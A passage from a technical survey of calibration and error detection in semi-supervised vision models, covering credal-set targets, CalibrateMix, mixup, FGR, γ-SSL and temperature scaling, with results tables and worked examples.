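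The disagreement scores and the confidence score each helped slightly. Average overlap between predicted and true regions was 86.2% with both, 85.7% without the disagreement scores and 85.2% without the confidence score. On pancreas scans, the pseudo-labels covered more than 86% of the organ, compared with 56% to 64% for the baseline, and were about as precise or more so.

*Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* reports overlap scores as its main results, and its appendix adds only distances between the predicted and true surfaces. Neither measures calibration, and the paper warns against taking its results as proof of calibration or of robustness to new scanners.

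The paper also criticises how researchers choose which network to report. Its heart and pancreas benchmarks have no separate validation set, so some studies save checkpoints during training and report the one with the best test score. A hospital can't do this, because it has no labels for its future patients. To measure the effect, the paper reports both the best and the last checkpoint from five TCSeg training runs per setting. With six labelled pancreas scans, median overlap was 82.2% for the best checkpoint and 81.1% for the last. That difference is larger than TCSeg's 0.3-point lead over its strongest rival on best-checkpoint scores.

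The choice of checkpoint affects calibration results too. Loh and colleagues measured ECE near the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. Because confidence kept rising in their FixMatch and UDA runs after accuracy peaked, the final networks were probably worse calibrated than the reported ones. Their comparison may therefore understate how much the Bayesian layer would help someone who uses the final network.

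### Replacing a target with a set

*Credal Self-Supervised Learning*, a 2021 method that is semi-supervised despite its name, uses sets of plausible distributions as its targets. If the weakly altered view favours class $c$, the set contains every distribution that gives $c$ at least a minimum probability:

$$Q=\{p : p_c\ge 1-\alpha\}$$

The method adjusts the network's probabilities to match the expected class frequencies, then sets $\alpha$ to one minus the resulting confidence. Suppose the network assigns "pedestrian" an adjusted probability of 0.80 on the weakly altered view, so $\alpha$ is 0.20. If it assigns 0.85 on the strongly altered view, that prediction lies inside the set and the loss is zero. If it instead predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), with pedestrian listed first, the loss is the divergence from the closest permitted distribution, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), which is 0.09. Training then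 raises the pedestrian probability towards 0.80 but no further.

The method needs no confidence mask because when the model is uncertain about an image, the set is large and constrains training only weakly. This helps early in training. After an eighth of the usual training on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the method's error rate was 10.0%, compared with 14.7% for FixMatch with its usual threshold.

The table gives results after full training with 40 labels, in percent, averaged over five runs. The second row is FixMatch with the same kind of class-frequency adjustment as the last row, so it is the fairest comparison for that row. The third row uses label smoothing, with more smoothing for less confident predictions.

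| Target | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | SVHN error | SVHN ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (FixMatch) | 11.4 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Hard, adjusted | 7.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Smoothed | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Credal set | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing adjusted hard targets with credal sets lowered ECE by 1.6 points and the error rate by 1.2 points, so average confidence barely changed. The SVHN comparison is less certain because ECE varied widely between runs.

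On SVHN, the network trained with smoothed targets has a higher ECE than error rate. It must have been underconfident on some images, because confidence can't exceed 100% and overconfidence alone therefore can't push ECE above the error rate. Training with a smoothed target lowers any predicted probability above the target, while a credal set leaves that probability alone. A credal set therefore can't correct a prediction that is already too confident. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.96, the set requires at least 0.96 for that class.

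### Mixing easy and hard images

In semi-supervised learning, mixup may blend two images that both have wrong pseudo-labels. *CalibrateMix*, from November 2025, found that after 9,000 epochs on CIFAR-100, FixMatch and FlexMatch were still training on wrong pseudo-labels for more than 13% of the unlabelled data.

CalibrateMix chooses a labelled image and a pseudo-labelled one to blend, so at least one label in every pair is true.

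1. **Scoring difficulty.** For each image, the program subtracts the largest other logit from the logit of the labelled or pseudo-labelled class. It averages this margin over training, giving more weight to recent steps for unlabelled images.
2. **Splitting the batch.** Images with margins at or above the batch median count as easy and the rest as hard, with separate medians for labelled and unlabelled images.
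3. **Pairing.** The program matches each easy labelled image with a hard pseudo-labelled one, and each hard labelled image with an easy pseudo-labelled one. It picks the partner at random from the 5% that look least similar to the network.
4. **Mixing.** The network trains on the blended images and labels, as well as on the usual labelled and unlabelled losses.

For example, blending 40% of a labelled cyclist image with 60% of a hard image that the network classifies as "pedestrian" gives a target of 0.4 cyclist and 0.6 pedestrian. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the target is still mostly wrong, but it no longer trains the network towards full confidence in the mistake. FixMatch's own loss still trains it towards full confidence if the unblended image passes the mask.

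The table shows the effect on FixMatch for CIFAR-100, in percent, with different numbers of labels per class.

| Training | Error, 4 labels | ECE, 4 labels | Error, 25 labels | ECE, 25 labels | Error, 100 labels | ECE, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 44.5 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| With random mixup | 50.5 | 38.1 | 27.2 | 14.8 | 20.8 | 8.7 |
| With CalibrateMix | 44.1 | 35.4 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 22.3 | 8.7 |

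With 25 labels per class, CalibrateMix lowered ECE by 8.5 points. About 7 of these points came from lower confidence and only 1.5 from fewer errors, unlike the gains from the Bayesian layer on FixMatch. But random mixup achieved three quarters of the reduction and had a lower error rate than CalibrateMix. With 100 labels per class, random mixup matched CalibrateMix's ECE and again made fewer errors.

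With four labels per class, random mixup raised both error and ECE. CalibrateMix avoided this but hardly improved on plain FixMatch, so its careful pairing helped little where overconfidence was greatest. The results were better with SoftMatch, where ECE fell from 26.4% to 23.1%.

The FlexMatch results are harder to interpret. With 25 labels per class, *CalibrateMix* reports an ECE of 29.5% and an error rate of 27.7% for FlexMatch. Overconfidence alone can't make ECE higher than the error rate, so the network may have been underconfident on some images, or the two figures may come from different checkpoints.

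ECE can be misleading without accuracy. In another of the paper's experiments, on CIFAR-100 with SoftMatch, a variant that mixed all kinds of pairs from the start of training, with no warm-up, had a lower ECE than CalibrateMix (16.5% versus 23.1%) but misclassified 87% of the test images.

### When remedies make a network underconfident

Each of these remedies can lower confidence, so combining them can lower it too far. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* for supervised networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they added mixup to three kinds of ensemble, accuracy improved each time but calibration got worse.

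Suppose each network in an ensemble is 85% accurate with an average confidence of 90%. Averaging their predictions might raise accuracy to 87% and lower confidence to 87%, which removes the overconfidence. If mixup had already lowered each network's confidence to 84%, averaging might lower it further to 80%, leaving the ensemble underconfident by 7 points. Wen and colleagues found that label smoothing had a similar effect on ensembles, especially when it moved 20% or more of the probability away from the true class.

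One method adjusted mixup separately for each class. After each epoch, it compared the network's confidence with its accuracy on validation images from each class, and turned mixup off for classes on which the network was underconfident. Cars and ships received mixup in fewer than 10% of epochs, while cats and dogs received it in more than 80%. On ImageNet, this lowered the ensemble's ECE from 2.1% with ordinary mixup to 1.5%, but reduced accuracy by 0.1 points. A team with only 40 labels in total would have too few images to estimate accuracy for each class.

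The same problem appears in semi-supervised learning when *CalibrateMix* adds label smoothing to SoftMatch. On CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class, ECE rose from 2.2% to 7.0%. The smoothed targets had a top probability of 0.91, but the network was right about 96% of the time. If the ECE and the 4.5% error rate come from the same checkpoint, some predictions must have been underconfident. With both smoothing and the CalibrateMix method, ECE was 6.5%, compared with 1.4% for CalibrateMix without smoothing.

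On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, smoothing cut SoftMatch's ECE from 19.6% to 7.9%, and combining both remedies cut it to 6.3%. The right amount of restraint therefore depends on how overconfident the network already is, which a team with few labels can't measure precisely. Domain shift also changes the right amount, as it did for the underconfident Noisy Student networks.

### Whether the gains survive a shift

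Loh and colleagues, *CalibrateMix* and *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* report their main calibration results on source images. *CalibrateMix* argues that blending dissimilar images imitates out-of-distribution inputs, but its benchmarks don't test this claim.

Whether a reduction in ECE lasts in a new domain may depend partly on how the method achieved it. Credal sets and the Bayesian layer added to FixMatch lowered ECE mainly by raising accuracy. Accuracy gains can disappear in a new domain, as FixMatch's did on the tissue slides. Mixup lowered confidence directly, and that effect may carry over more easily.

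*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods for supervised networks on artificial corruptions and on three natural shifts from the WILDS benchmark. The table gives ECE in percent on the shifted images.

| Supervised training | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Tissue slides | Wildlife | Satellite |
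|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2 | 12.2 | 15.0 | 41.9 |
| Label smoothing | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 33.6 |
| Mixup | 12.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 25.2 |
| AugMix | 16.1 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 48.7 |

Mixup still improved calibration under all four shifts. Under the natural shifts, its accuracy stayed within 2 points of ordinary training, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. Its ECE on the satellite images was still 25%. Temperature scaling removed most of mixup's advantage on two of the natural shifts. After scaling, ordinary training had an ECE of 3.6% on wildlife and 5.7% on satellite images, compared with 3.9% and 5.5% for mixup. Mixup kept a clear lead only on the slides, where its ECE was 2.1%, compared with 6.2% for ordinary training.

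AugMix helped on corrupted images but raised ECE on all three natural shifts. Its accuracy also fell sharply, for example from 87% to 71% on the slides, so its settings may have been wrong for these datasets. Even so, its success on artificial corruptions didn't carry over to images from a new hospital or camera.

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR), needs no images from the target domain. It removes fine detail from some of the training images, much as strong JPEG compression does, because networks often rely on fine textures that change between domains. Filtering alone lowered confidence too far on familiar images, giving an ECE of 11.7% on clean CIFAR-100. FGR therefore computes a second gradient, $g_{\text{cal}}$, from a calibration loss on the unfiltered labelled images. If it conflicts with the main gradient $g$, meaning that $g\cdot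 g_{\text{cal}}<0$, the program removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{new}}=g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cal}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{cal}}$$

For example, if $g=(3,-2)$ and $g_{\text{cal}}=(0,1)$, the new gradient is $(3,0)$. A small training step in that direction barely changes the calibration loss. With this correction, ECE on clean CIFAR-100 fell to 2.8%, while ECE on corrupted images was 10.5%, close to the 9.7% from filtering alone.

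In the comparison with other training methods, FGR had an ECE of 8.5% on corrupted CIFAR-100 and 2.4% on the slides, just below mixup's 2.6%. Larger changes in appearance remained difficult. On Office-Home, networks trained on three image styles and tested on the fourth were only 34% accurate, and FGR lowered their ECE from 36.5% to 20.4%. On the slides, a small vision transformer became better calibrated but less accurate, with ECE falling from 16.3% to 10.1% and accuracy from 82.4% to 76.0%.

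FGR's calibration loss depends on labelled training images, which would cause a further problem in semi-supervised learning. A network that has memorised 40 labelled images classifies them all correctly, so the best-calibrated confidence on those images is 100%. The loss would then preserve high confidence instead of restraining it, unless researchers held out some of their few labelled images.

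## Learning uncertainty from unlabelled images of the new domain

If a segmentation network labels the same patch of ground "terrain" in one view of a photograph and "vegetation" in another, at least one of the labels is wrong. Consistency regularisation trains the network to reduce such disagreements. Researchers can also treat them as signs of error and train the network to assign higher uncertainty where they occur. Williams and colleagues did this in 2024 for driving images from a new domain, using a method they call γ-SSL (SSL stands for semi-supervised learning).

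### When disagreement reveals errors

The method assumes that consistent predictions are usually right. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) provides some evidence for this. It found that two separately trained supervised networks disagreed on about the same share of unlabelled test images as each got wrong, so their disagreement rate could be used to estimate their error rate without extra labelled data.

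The rate at which two training runs disagree matches the average error rate of a single run if the runs are calibrated as a group. Suppose that on each image in a set, 80% of runs answer "pedestrian" and 20% answer "cyclist". Two runs picked at random disagree with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.32. If 80% of the images show pedestrians and the rest show cyclists, a random run is wrong with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is also 0.32. If only 60% show pedestrians, the error rate rises to 0.44, but the disagreement rate is still 0.32.

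Kirsch and Gal (2022) raise this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They show that an ensemble's calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when people most want to estimate the error rate. Checking the calibration on a new dataset would require labels.

*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) compared 150 models and found that those whose predictions changed less when images were rotated or turned grey tended to be more accurate, on both ordinary and shifted test sets. For the grey images, the correlation was above 0.84. This comparison ranks whole models, but it doesn't show which of a model's predictions are wrong.

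Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild alterations to each image, such as a 2° rotation and JPEG compression, and counted how many left the predicted class unchanged. Across 16 combinations of supervised network and dataset, this count was worse than softmax confidence at separating right from wrong predictions, with an average AUROC of 0.700 compared with 0.876.

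Their explanation is that an alteration can change the predicted class only if it closes the gap between the two highest logits. If $m$ is that gap and $\Delta$ is the change in the logits, a changed prediction requires

$$m\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

With logits of 4 and 1, the gap is 3, so flipping the prediction requires moving the logits a Euclidean distance of at least 2.1. Predictions with a small gap flip most easily, and softmax confidence already identifies most of those. Consistency added information on images corrupted by noise, but not under other kinds of shift.

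Consistent predictions across altered views of an image are not a reliable sign of accuracy when a network makes the same mistake in every view. On retinal scans, the networks that Kalita and Singh tested kept their predicted class under more than 90% of the alterations but were right on only 57% to 66% of the scans. The training and test sets contained different proportions of each disease, and correcting for this closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports that the predictions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, also tended to stay the same across altered views even when they were wrong.

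### How γ-SSL marks pixels as certain or uncertain

γ-SSL uses the altered views only during training. In use, the network makes one pass over an image, gives each pixel a class and marks it as certain or uncertain.

For each pixel, the network computes a feature, a list of 256 numbers scaled to unit length. Each class's prototype is the average feature of all its labelled source pixels, rescaled to unit length. A pixel's score for a class is the cosine similarity between its feature and the class's prototype, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

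The threshold γ then joins the list of scores as if it belonged to one more class, "none of the known classes". For scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the probability of this extra class is

$$P(\text{none})=\frac{e^{\gamma/0.07}}{e^{\gamma/0.07}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/0.07}}$$

where 0.07 is a fixed temperature. The table shows two invented pixels with γ at 0.70.

| Pixel shows | Cyclist score | Pedestrian score | Car score | Probability of cyclist | Probability of none |
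|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Horse | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

Without the extra class, the network would label the horse pixel "cyclist" with a confidence of 0.58. With it, the network marks the pixel as uncertain because none of the three scores reaches γ.

Training has to find a value for γ without target labels. Each step works as follows.

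1. **Two views.** The program makes two versions of an unlabelled target image. One of them is an enlarged crop of part of the other, and both have altered colours. The network segments both, and the program lines up the pixels they share.
2. **Consistency.** It counts the pixels that get the same class in both views.
3. **Threshold.** It sets γ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of consistent ones. If 70% of the pixels in a batch are consistent, γ is the score that 30% of them fall below.
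4. **Loss.** It trains the two views to agree, but only on the certain pixels.

If $M_i$ is 1 for a certain pixel and 0 for an uncertain one, and $H_i$ is the cross-entropy between the two views' predictions, the loss is

$$L_c=\frac{\sum_i M_i H_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

Only the shares of certain and consistent pixels have to match, so an inconsistent pixel with a high score still counts as certain, and a consistent one with a low score counts as uncertain. The loss pulls the features of certain pixels towards the prototypes and does not move the uncertain ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. Williams and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop, since better features also make consistency a better guide to accuracy. They first train the network without the consistency loss so that the loop starts well.

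### Keeping the features from collapsing

When Williams and colleagues trained on the target images with the consistency loss alone, the target features tended to gather around a few prototypes, most of them for the wrong class. The views then agreed almost perfectly whatever the images showed, so γ could no longer separate right predictions from wrong ones.

Two further losses counteract this. One spreads the target features apart by penalising each pair of features $z_i$ and $z_j$ by

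$$e^{-2\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}$$

The penalty is 1 for identical features and 0.0003 for opposite ones. The other loss pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour. Without it, the network could spread the features by bunching the prototypes together far from the uncertain pixels. A third loss, on the labelled source images, preserves what the network has learned about the classes.

The model also sends one view through an ordinary segmentation layer and the other through the prototypes, and the consistency loss does not directly update either the layer or the prototypes. When both views took the same route, the features nearly always collapsed, typically onto the prototype for "road". With separate routes but without the two spreading losses, the features did not fully collapse, but AUROC on London images fell from 0.895 to 0.815.

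### The SAX benchmark

For their test, Williams and colleagues labelled every pixel in about 700 images from the Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) driving project, taken in London, the New Forest (a rural area of southern England) and the Scottish Highlands. They trained a separate network for each domain, using labelled images from Cityscapes and unlabelled images from that domain. A network trained only on Cityscapes labelled 57% of pixels correctly in London, 54% in the New Forest and 39% in Scotland. Pixels showing unknown classes counted as errors.

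The table compares γ-SSL with three ways of scoring a supervised network's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. "London first" means the network trained on unlabelled London images before those from the target domain. AUPR here treats correctly classified pixels as the positive class, so a more accurate network tends to score higher.

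| Method | AUROC, London | AUROC, New Forest | AUROC, Scotland | AUPR, London | AUPR, New Forest | AUPR, Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.711 | 0.631 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.663 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.878 | 0.889 | 0.744 |
| γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.949 | 0.921 | 0.726 |
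| γ-SSL, London first | – | 0.880 | 0.859 | – | 0.942 | 0.887 |

The paper's headline gains, up to 10.7% in AUROC and 19.2% in AUPR, are relative increases for the London-first version in Scotland. The AUROC gain is over the next best method, plain γ-SSL, which has no London stage. The AUPR gain is over Monte Carlo dropout, which had a higher AUPR in Scotland than plain γ-SSL. An intermediate domain seems necessary to make consistency a useful guide when the target is very different from the source.

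A method that detects errors better can produce fewer usable predictions. In the New Forest, with each method at its best threshold, 80% of γ-SSL's pixels were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, compared with 75% for dropout. But only 48% of γ-SSL's pixels were correct and certain, compared with 63% for dropout. The London-first version reached 61%.

More varied labelled data can also reduce γ-SSL's advantage. When Williams and colleagues replaced Cityscapes with the larger, more diverse Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD) dataset, an ensemble of ten supervised networks reached an AUROC of 0.866 in Scotland, slightly above the 0.855 of the London-first version. But γ-SSL was much faster, handling about 183 images a second on the same graphics processor, compared with 20 for dropout and at most 17 for the ensemble.

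### What the unlabelled images contribute

Williams and colleagues removed parts of γ-SSL one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives AUROC for four versions, all of which measure uncertainty by similarity to the prototypes.

| Training | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| Consistency on every target pixel | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
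| γ-SSL with Cityscapes images as the unlabelled set | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |

Training the network to be consistent on every target pixel was no better for detecting errors than training without target images. Error detection improved only when the network could leave pixels out. This improvement also required images from the target domain, so it is evidence about arrangement (b), not about a shift that appears only at deployment.

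Replacing the mask's cut-off with a gradual weight for each pixel reduced accuracy in London from 70% to 58%. Using a separate threshold for each class instead reduced accuracy to 65% and made errors harder to detect. SoftMatch's weights and FlexMatch's thresholds may still suit the aim of those methods, which is to classify more images correctly.

A network trained this way can also detect errors in places it has never seen. On WildDash, a collection of driving images from around the world in varied weather and light, the version trained on London and then Scotland had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.803 for the best supervised method, an ensemble.

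### Masked γ-SSL

γ-SSL is delicate to train because it can collapse. *Masked γ-SSL* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the method by using two networks that both start from DINO, a family of image models pretrained without labels.

The first network learns to segment labelled Cityscapes images, and its weights are then frozen. The second network learns from the same labels while also training on unlabelled target images. It receives each target image twice, once whole and once with about half of its patches hidden. If it can't reproduce the frozen network's labels from the visible half, the image probably contains something unfamiliar. Patches are hidden independently of each other, because hiding a whole region could remove all of a distant traffic light and leave nothing to infer it from.

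A pixel is consistent if the second network's prediction from the masked image matches the frozen network's prediction from the whole image. The method again sets the threshold γ so that the share of pixels classed as certain equals the share that are consistent. Here γ applies to the second network's softmax confidence on the whole image, so the method uses no prototypes or extra class. The loss trains the second network to match a sharpened version of the frozen network's prediction, but only on the pixels classed as certain. Because the frozen network can't drift towards a trivial solution, the method doesn't need the losses that spread the features.

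### When consistency overstates accuracy

Setting γ this way gives the right number of certain pixels only if consistency and accuracy are equal. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a batch are consistent but only 70% of the frozen network's labels are correct. For 100 pixels, the counts might be as follows.

| Frozen network's label | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66 | 4 |
| Wrong | 14 | 16 |

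The program marks the 80 most confident pixels as certain. Only 70 labels are correct, so at least 10 of the certain pixels are labelled wrongly, even if the second network is more confident on every correct pixel than on any wrong one. If the certain pixels are exactly the consistent ones, 14 are wrong. The loss then makes the second network more confident in those labels. If it learns to copy more of the frozen network's mistakes, consistency might rise to 85% while accuracy stays at 70%, and at least 15 wrong pixels would be marked as certain.

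The opposite can happen if hiding patches makes the task too hard. If only 60% of pixels were consistent, the model would mark at least 10 correct ones as uncertain. This is usually the safer mistake for a vehicle, but the vehicle can't drive if too much of the road is marked uncertain.

AUPR can't reveal either problem because it covers every threshold. Williams and colleagues compared the original γ-SSL's trained threshold, γ, with one chosen on 20 labelled target images, and γ performed almost as well. This is encouraging for teams without target labels, but the result may not hold in a domain where the network is more often consistently wrong.

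### Results by domain and starting network

The table gives AUPR for networks that started from DINOv2, the newer version of DINO. Each Masked γ-SSL network was trained on unlabelled images from the domain in its column. The other methods used only the labelled Cityscapes images.

| Method | London | New Forest | Scotland | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, all weights fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.861 | 0.940 |
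| Softmax confidence, DINOv2 weights frozen | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.931 | 0.970 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.933 | 0.967 |
| Masked γ-SSL | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.972 |

Masked γ-SSL had the highest AUPR in all four domains, but only by small margins. Much of its improvement over the original γ-SSL probably comes from the pretrained network. In Scotland, softmax confidence with frozen DINOv2 weights was enough to reach an AUPR of 0.931, while the original London-first γ-SSL, which did not use DINO, reached 0.887.

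The starting network also affects how much there is to gain from the unlabelled images.

| Starting network | London, softmax | London, masked | Scotland, softmax | Scotland, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 0.913 | 0.956 | 0.859 | 0.920 |
| DINOv2 | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.960 |

With all weights fine-tuned on Cityscapes, the networks that started from DINOv1 and DINOv2 had almost the same AUPR in Scotland. After uncertainty training, the DINOv2 network's AUPR was clearly higher. Williams and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on labelled images makes a network lose some of its general knowledge, and that training on target images preserves more of it. The DINOv2 versions of Masked γ-SSL beat the DINOv1 versions in every shifted domain, even when only the DINOv1 version had trained on images from that domain.

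Masking was also less sensitive to its settings than cropping. In the New Forest, the $F_{0.5}$ score (like F1, but with more weight on precision) was 0.945 with a quarter of the patches hidden and 0.951 with three quarters hidden. Two versions that used crops, as in the original method, scored 0.926 and 0.891.

### How these masks differ from FixMatch's

FixMatch and both versions of γ-SSL leave uncertain predictions out of the loss on unlabelled images. They differ in how they choose the threshold and what they do with it after training.

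FixMatch's threshold stays fixed as confidence rises, whereas γ-SSL's threshold, γ, depends on how often predictions disagree. If predictions are inconsistent for 20% of pixels, 20% stay uncertain, however high their confidence. γ-SSL's training also makes uncertain pixels easier to recognise, and the uncertainty mask is part of its output. FixMatch doesn't train the network to express uncertainty, because images below the threshold have no effect on the unlabelled loss. It discards its mask after training and assigns a class to every image.

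*Barely-Supervised Learning* (Lucas, Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2022) uses the images that FixMatch leaves out. The method groups images by their features and trains the network to place two views of each uncertain image in the same group. Together with two improvements to the choice of pseudo-labels, this raised accuracy on STL-10 from 35.8% to 64.2% with four labels per class. The aim was still to classify more images correctly, and the network had no way to flag uncertain predictions.

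γ-SSL's mask still shares one weakness with FixMatch's, which is that it can't catch a mistake that is both confident and consistent.

### Detecting errors without target images

Work from 2026 has mostly tried to detect errors under shift without collecting images from the target domain. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses one labelled source dataset to train a network to segment objects that a user points out. It generates altered images on which the network's uncertainty no longer matches its errors, and trains the network on those. It tests the network on 23 other domains, including scientific images and footage from body-worn cameras.

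Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, add a second score to a supervised classifier after training. To compute it, they remove the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, then measure in the remaining directions how far a new image lies from training images of its predicted class. Combining this distance with softmax confidence matched or improved the ranking of errors in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. Gains were larger for networks whose softmax confidence ranked errors poorly.

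Shin and Kim found that distances reflecting how well the classes separate add little once softmax confidence is included. γ-SSL's prototypes measure something similar, but its training changes the features, and Williams and colleagues didn't test the two scores together. The newer method is also harder to use in semi-supervised projects, because it needs the distance to the 100th nearest training image in the class and so couldn't run with four labels per class.

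### Error detection and calibrated probabilities

The γ-SSL studies measure how well a network separates the pixels it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, but not whether its probabilities are calibrated. A network can separate these pixels well and still have miscalibrated probabilities.

The training also gives reason to doubt the probabilities, because Masked γ-SSL sharpens its targets, which raises confidence on the pixels marked certain whether or not their labels are right. In the example with 70 correct labels out of 100, at most 87.5% of those pixels are correct, but nothing in the loss keeps their confidence near that level. A vehicle could use the mask to decide which parts of the road to treat with caution, but the network's probabilities would need a separate check before the vehicle used them to compare risks. The calibration results of Li and colleagues don't establish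 whether these probabilities are reliable, because their networks did not learn to flag their own errors.

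## Correcting confidence after training

A team can also leave a trained network as it is and correct only the confidence it reports, which researchers call post-hoc calibration. The standard tool is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy doesn't change. The program finds $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled images held out from training.

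Suppose a network separates two classes, and its logits differ by 4 on every source image. Its confidence is 0.98, but only 90% of its answers are right. The loss is lowest when confidence is 0.90, which corresponds to a logit difference of 2.20, so the temperature $T$ is 4/2.20, or 1.82. On foggy images, the difference shrinks to 3 and accuracy falls to 70%. The corrected confidence is 0.84, which is better than the original 0.95 but still 14 points too high. The right temperature for fog would be 3.54.

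### Why a source temperature fails

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, trace the problem to the number of mistakes in the calibration set. Wrong predictions account for most of the negative log-likelihood, so fitting to a set with more mistakes produces lower confidence. To test this, they drew calibration sets with different shares of wrong predictions from the same ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images only when the calibration set's error rate was similar to the test set's. A mismatch in error rate is therefore enough to spoil the correction, even if the images look the same.

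A temperature fitted to source data usually still reduces calibration error under domain shift. For a supervised ResNet-152, it lowered ECE from 24.6% to 15.8% on sketches of ImageNet classes and from 50.9% to 42.6% on photographs selected to fool a similar network. More flexible corrections can increase calibration error. On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a spline (a smooth curve) fitted to clean images raised ECE from 19.4% to 33.8%.

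### Labels spent on calibration

Twenty labels are too few to fit even the single number in temperature scaling. If the two-class network is right on 90% of source images, it will get all 20 held-out images right about 12% of the time. The best temperature is then as close to zero as the program allows, and confidence rises to almost 1. About 13% of the time, the network will get 16 or fewer right, and the corrected confidence will be 0.80 or below. The correction would therefore leave confidence off by about 10 points or more in about a quarter of such projects, even with no domain shift.

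Those 20 labels could have gone into training. FixMatch made far more errors in the *CalibrateMix* experiments with four labels per class than with 25, so holding out labels for calibration can make a small project's model much less accurate. The training labels can't be reused for calibration once the network has memorised them. A team could fit the temperature with half its labels held out, then keep it and retrain on all of them. But the retrained network would be more accurate and might need a different temperature.

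### Eight tasks with natural shifts

The broadest comparison of corrections under natural shifts comes from Imperial College London, where Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 supervised classifiers on eight tasks.

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, photographs of animals | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
| Entity30, photographs of varied objects | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
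| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, prevalence, population |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | Scanner, prevalence, population |
| Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | Location, prevalence |
| DomainNet, photographs to drawings and paintings | 345 | Image type, prevalence |

For each task, they trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models, or five for the medical tasks. They trained every network with each of five losses: ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. Entropy regularisation rewards less confident predictions, and focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies well.

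They then compared ten post-hoc methods, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy) and energy-based calibration (which sets a separate temperature for each image based on the overall size of its logits).

**Unrelated images.** Energy-based calibration uses some images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other methods such images too, by adding photographs of textures equal to about 10% of the calibration set. They labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. For single networks, this gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. Once every method had the extra images, statistical tests found no significant difference between them.

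Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature, so the textures can help only by changing it. Suppose the two-class network's calibration set has 100 source images, and the team adds 10 textures on which the logits also differ by 4. The best temperature then rises from 1.82 to 2.17.

| Temperature fitted on | $T$ | Source confidence (accuracy 0.90) | Fog confidence (accuracy 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
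| Nothing | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Source images | 1.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Source images and textures | 2.17 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fog images | 3.54 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The textures contain no information about fog. They lower the network's confidence on all images, which improves calibration in fog but leaves the network underconfident on source images. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on five of the eight tasks.

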